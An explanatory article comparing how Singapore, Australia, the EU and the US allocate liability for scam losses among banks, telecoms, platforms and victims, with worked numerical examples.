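Singapore announced its Shared Responsibility Framework in February 2022, after scammers took S$13.7 million from about 800 customers of the bank OCBC, an average of roughly S$17,000 each. The framework covers banks, certain payment firms and mobile networks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024).

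Suppose a customer follows a link in a text message that appears to come from her bank and types her login details into a fake website. A scammer then moves S$20,000 out of her account. If her bank neglected one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only her telephone company neglected its duties, the telephone company bears the loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears it. Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023) reports that the regulators called this order a "waterfall" when they proposed it.

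If b is the chance that the bank neglected a duty and t is the chance that the telephone company did, and the two are independent, the chance that the victim bears the loss is:

(1 − b)(1 − t)

If b were 10 per cent and t were 5 per cent, about 86 per cent of the victims would get nothing. Firms that do their duties better have to repay fewer victims, though there should also be fewer victims. A telephone company pays nothing when the bank was also at fault, which slightly weakens its reason to be careful.

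Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, defended the design, saying that making firms pay for neglecting their duties would encourage everyone involved to be vigilant, according to Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams*. Reed Smith notes that after a public consultation, the regulators added a duty for banks to watch accounts for signs of fraud.

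Singapore's telecommunications and media regulator, IMDA (2023), says the framework covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing. Deloitte adds that the framework excludes malware scams and non-digital scams. Someone who types a password into a fake website therefore has a claim, but someone who reads it out to a caller may not.

The framework does not cover payments that victims knowingly make, even when a scammer has deceived them. The regulators built it around phishing because phishing caused a sizeable share of unauthorised transactions. According to The Asian Banker, they included telephone companies because banks use text messages as an official channel. But a telephone company that blocked every fake bank text could not stop a customer from paying a fake investment adviser she met through an advertisement.

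This exclusion rules out most scams. According to The Edge Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 86 per cent of the cases reported in the first half of 2024, so the framework could have applied to at most 14 per cent.

### Police powers over a victim's account

Singapore also tries to stop some victims from making the payment themselves. Since 1 July 2025, police there have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are, according to Singapore Law Watch. The order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and the use of credit, and it also applies at bank counters.

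To issue a restriction order, police must have reason to believe that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Protection from Scams Bill passed to empower Police to issue restriction orders* (2025) says the order is meant to give police more time to convince the person. China Daily's *Singapore's new anti-scam law empowers police to restrict suspected victims' bank access* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Home Affairs calls the order "a last resort" after other attempts to persuade the person have failed.

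An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times, according to Rajah & Tann. Someone who has broken no law could lose normal use of their money for 180 days. They can ask the police to let them use some of it for daily expenses and bills, and the police decide each request separately. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the commissioner's decision is final.

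One defence of the law is that it helps people do what they actually want. A woman who believes she is investing does not want to give her savings to a thief, and a few weeks' delay would do her little harm if the investment were real. The law can also protect people who don't suspect a scam, which call-backs and bank warnings often fail to do.

But police will sometimes be wrong, and people are entitled to make investments that others think foolish. Someone who has to explain their grocery spending to the police loses privacy as well as control of their money. An appeal offers weak protection because the head of the police force that issued the order decides it. The prospect of an order might also discourage victims from telling anyone about the payments.

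A calculation that considered only money would justify far too many orders. Suppose an order saves a real victim S$50,000 half of the time, because half of them come to see that they were being scammed, and costs someone who was not being scammed S$2,000 in missed payments and distress. If p is the chance that the person is a victim, the order is worthwhile when:

p × S$25,000 > (1 − p) × S$2,000

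This is true whenever p is above about 7 per cent. Police who followed this rule could freeze the accounts of 12 people who were not being scammed for each victim they tried to help. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much that police must try persuasion first. An independent appeal and a higher standard of evidence for each extension would also make the power easier to justify.

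### What Australia requires and when

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The government's choice of which industries it would cover took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The Australian Treasury (2026) lists banking, telecommunications and "key digital platforms" as the first sectors. In the draft, the platforms were social media, instant messaging and search engines, according to Bright Law's *Mandatory scams prevention requirement for banks, telcos and digital platforms*.

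GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* points out that the draft left out dating apps and online marketplaces. Many romance scams start on dating apps, and many purchase scams start on marketplaces. A scammer who meets someone on a dating app may later move the conversation to a messaging service that the rules cover, but the dating app has the first chance to remove a fake profile.

Businesses in the designated sectors will have to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and have internal policies for doing so. For a deepfake investment ad, a platform might check the advertiser, look for signs of fraud, pass information to the authorities, take the ad down and deal with victims' complaints.

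Very little of this is in force yet. Businesses have had to belong to an external complaints scheme since 1 September 2026, but Baker McKenzie (2026) expects most of the other duties to begin on 31 March 2027. Someone who loses money in December 2026 therefore cannot rely on the main duties. The detailed codes were still drafts when the government designated the sectors.

From March 2027, a victim can complain to the business and then, if its answer is unsatisfactory, to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). Martin (2026) reports on the preparations in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*. Using one complaints body for platforms, telephone companies and banks should help victims, who rarely know which of them had the best chance to stop the scam. AFCA also reached an agreement with the telecommunications ombudsman (TIO) in September 2026. The new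 complaints system could change how businesses share responsibility for losses, according to *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* (Libatique, 2026).

Victims can also sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Compensation generally depends on showing that a business failed in its duties, but the government has proposed that businesses automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. This would save time on small claims but create a sharp cut-off. A victim who lost A$2,900 would get it all back, while one who lost A$3,100 and had a 30 per cent chance of winning a complaint would get back A$930 on average.

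Penalties can reach A$50 million for each breach. Whether they deter a company depends on how often regulators impose them. A platform that could save A$5 million by neglecting a duty would still gain, on average, if its chance of paying the maximum penalty were below one in ten. For comparison, Australians reported losing A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, according to The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026).

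Australian banks want the rules to concentrate on prevention. In its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), the Australian Banking Association asks for clear duties across all sectors and continued encouragement for customers to take sensible steps. It also wants Australia to become "a less, not more attractive target for scammers", presumably because it fears moral hazard and false claims. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, argues instead that victims bear the cost of failures by banks and regulators, while other countries have introduced stronger protection. The British rule suggests that a country can have both refunds and prevention.

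### Bank impersonation under the EU's new rules

The EU's Payment Services Regulation would go further than either system in one kind of case, but it is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that national governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the full Parliament has scheduled a vote for 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which would be around November 2028 if the EU publishes it in January 2027.

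Under the agreed text of the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on payment services* (2026), a bank must refund the full amount if a scammer poses as the bank and persuades a consumer to make a payment. The consumer has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that the consumer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent.

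The scammer must also have used a channel "attributed to" the bank, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. A copy of the bank's website or app counts. A call from an unknown mobile number may not count, even if the caller claims to work for the bank, so the refund could depend on what appeared on the victim's screen.

The text lists the fraud's novelty and complexity among the factors for judging gross negligence, so a convincing voice clone could help a customer's claim. The claim would be weaker if the customer had ignored a specific warning from the bank or had fallen for the same kind of fraud before.

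The refund does not cover people who pay a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser. The text says that manipulation can undermine a person's consent to a payment, and that limiting refunds to unauthorised transactions no longer makes sense. But it rejects a general right to refunds as too expensive for banks and likely to make customers less vigilant. It also tells courts to consider how a customer gave consent when they decide whether a payment was authorised, so some victims of other scams may still persuade a court that they did not authorise the payment.

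Banks must also refund customers if the banks' own checks fail. The table shows who repays the victim and whom the bank can then charge under the agreed text.

| What happened | Who repays the victim | Whom the bank can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else made the payment without permission | The victim's bank | Another payment firm at fault, or a platform that knew of the illegal content behind the fraud and left it up |
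| A scammer posed as the victim's bank | The victim's bank | The same |
| A faulty name check led to the wrong payment | The victim's bank | The receiving bank or another payment firm, if it caused the fault |
| The victim's bank cannot show that both banks monitored the payment for fraud | The victim's bank | Another payment firm at fault |
| A different impostor persuaded the victim to pay, and neither bank neglected a duty | Nobody | Nobody |

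A bank must also suspend a payment if it has good reason to suspect fraud. If it fails to do so, the customer bears no loss unless they took part in the fraud. Under the text, an unusual payment is not by itself a good enough reason for suspicion. Instant transfers in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has almost no time to question the customer.

The regulation would also weaken one protection that Europeans already have. In October 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute between a Polish bank and a customer who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, then used her login details to take about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that banks must refund unauthorised payments by the end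 of the next business day even if they think the customer was grossly negligent, and can try to recover the money from the customer only afterwards. Under the regulation, a bank with good reason to suspect gross negligence could investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to pay.

### When platforms have to repay banks

EU victims claim against the bank, which can then seek the money from the platform. The platform is liable only if it was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. TechRepublic's *EU Reaches Landmark Deal to Curb Online Payment Fraud* reports that René Repasi, who led the Parliament's work on the regulation, called this liability a "win for the Parliament".

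How much a platform owes therefore depends heavily on when it learns of the ad. Suppose an ad leads to 100 cases of bank impersonation, each costing $20,000. If the platform first learns of the ad after 60 victims have paid, and then leaves it up, it may owe banks $800,000 for the other 40. The banks would bear the first $1.2 million, which gives them a strong reason to report ads quickly, as the regulation also requires.

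The platform's liability covers only payments made by someone other than the victim and payments to people posing as the victim's bank. It leaves out investment scams, the frauds that most clearly depend on deepfake ads. If such an ad persuades someone to invest in a fake scheme, the platform does not have to repay the bank under this provision, even if the platform ignored repeated reports and the bank had to refund the customer because it had failed to monitor the payment.

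The regulation tackles those ads by requiring checks on advertisers instead. Very large platforms and search engines will have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for evidence that the provider is authorised, and refuse the ad if they don't get it. They must also make "best efforts" to check the evidence, but only as far as automated tools reasonably can. A scammer could copy a real firm's registration number, so the check will work much better if platforms also confirm that the advertiser represents that firm. Taiwan, by comparison, requires platforms to verify advertisers' identities.

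Telephone and internet companies will have to act against impersonation, including false caller numbers. Customers will also get payment limits, and any increase will take effect after four hours by default, so a scammer cannot get a victim to raise the limit and pay at once. Four hours may be too short, though, since the man who pretended to have kidnapped Deborah Del Mastro's daughter kept control of Del Mastro for five and a half hours.

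### Who would bear a loss of $20,000

Suppose a woman sees a deepfake ad in which a famous investor recommends a trading scheme. She leaves her phone number, a man calls, and she sends him $20,000 from her bank account. Or suppose the man instead poses as her bank when he calls, makes the bank's number appear on her phone, and persuades her to move the money to a "safe" account.

| Where she lives | She pays a fake investment adviser | She pays someone posing as her bank |
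|---|---|---|
| Singapore, now | She bears the loss | She bears the loss |
| Australia, from 31 March 2027 | Businesses that failed in their duties may have to compensate her; otherwise she bears it | The same |
| EU, probably from late 2028 | Her bank refunds her if its checks failed; otherwise she bears it | Her bank refunds her and may charge a platform that knowingly left the ad up |
| United States, now | She bears the loss unless a firm chooses to refund her | The same |

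In Singapore, a police order could stop her from sending more money, but it would not recover the first $20,000. In Australia, she could bring claims against several companies in the first version. The platform may have accepted the ad without proper checks, the phone company may have carried a suspicious call, and the bank may have missed signs of fraud. But she would have to wait while the companies argued over fault, and she might get nothing.

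In the EU, the adviser's victim would get a refund only if her bank had made a mistake. A large first payment to a stranger would not be enough to show that the bank should have stopped it. Her claim would be much stronger if the bank knew that earlier victims had reported the receiving account. Britain's refund rule would generally cover her in either case if she paid by domestic bank transfer.

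If she instead typed her login details into a fake bank website and the caller made the payment, her American bank would have to refund most or all of it. Her European bank would too, unless it could prove she had been grossly negligent. Singapore's framework would now cover her, but she would still bear the loss if both the bank and the telephone company had fulfilled their duties.

The American measures on payment fraud that have advanced most recently would give banks more freedom to act against it. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bills in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026), though members disagreed about whether federal standards should replace state ones. More freedom to stop a payment could help the woman before she loses her money, but she would still depend on a firm's goodwill for a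 refund. The Consumer Federation of America objects to the present rules for that reason.

### Paying for failures or paying for losses

Singapore and Australia mostly make companies pay when they fail to do something the rules require. Britain, and the EU in cases of bank impersonation, make banks pay even if they followed all the rules. The second approach gives banks more reason to look for new ways to prevent fraud.

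Suppose 100 customers of a bank would each lose $20,000 to fraud in a year. The bank makes the checks that regulators require, which prevent 40 of these losses. Another check, which no regulator has thought of, would cost the bank $200,000 and prevent 20 more losses, worth $400,000. If the bank has to refund customers only when it fails to make a required check, the extra check would save it nothing. If it has to refund every loss, the extra check would save it $400,000 in refunds, or $200,000 after the cost of the check.

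On the other hand, customers who know they may bear the loss have more reason to call and check before they pay. When duties are specific, companies also know what they must do, and regulators can impose such duties on platforms and telephone companies, which a rule for banks would not cover. Regulators can add duties as they learn, as Singapore did with fraud monitoring, though they will usually lag behind the scammers.

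When losses are divided according to who failed in their duties, the outcome also depends on who has to prove the failure. Customers cannot see how their bank monitored a payment or how many complaints a platform had received about an ad, so if they had to prove the failure, many good claims would probably be rejected for lack of evidence. The EU deals with part of this problem by making banks prove that they met their duties.

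The main Australian and EU duties have not begun, so nobody can yet measure their effect on losses. Singapore's total losses would be a poor measure of its framework's effect, because the framework excludes most scams and the police powers began seven months after it did. A fairer test would compare phishing losses that the framework covers with similar losses that it doesn't, before and after December 2024. Britain's estimated fall in losses is more relevant to the EU, but the British rule covers many scams for which the EU does not require a refund.

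The EU will at least collect some of the necessary figures. Payment firms will have to report how many fraud cases they refunded, how many they refused and why, and EU authorities will publish the totals each year. The European Commission must also review whether the right to a refund covers the appropriate situations, but its report is not due until seven years after the regulation enters into force.
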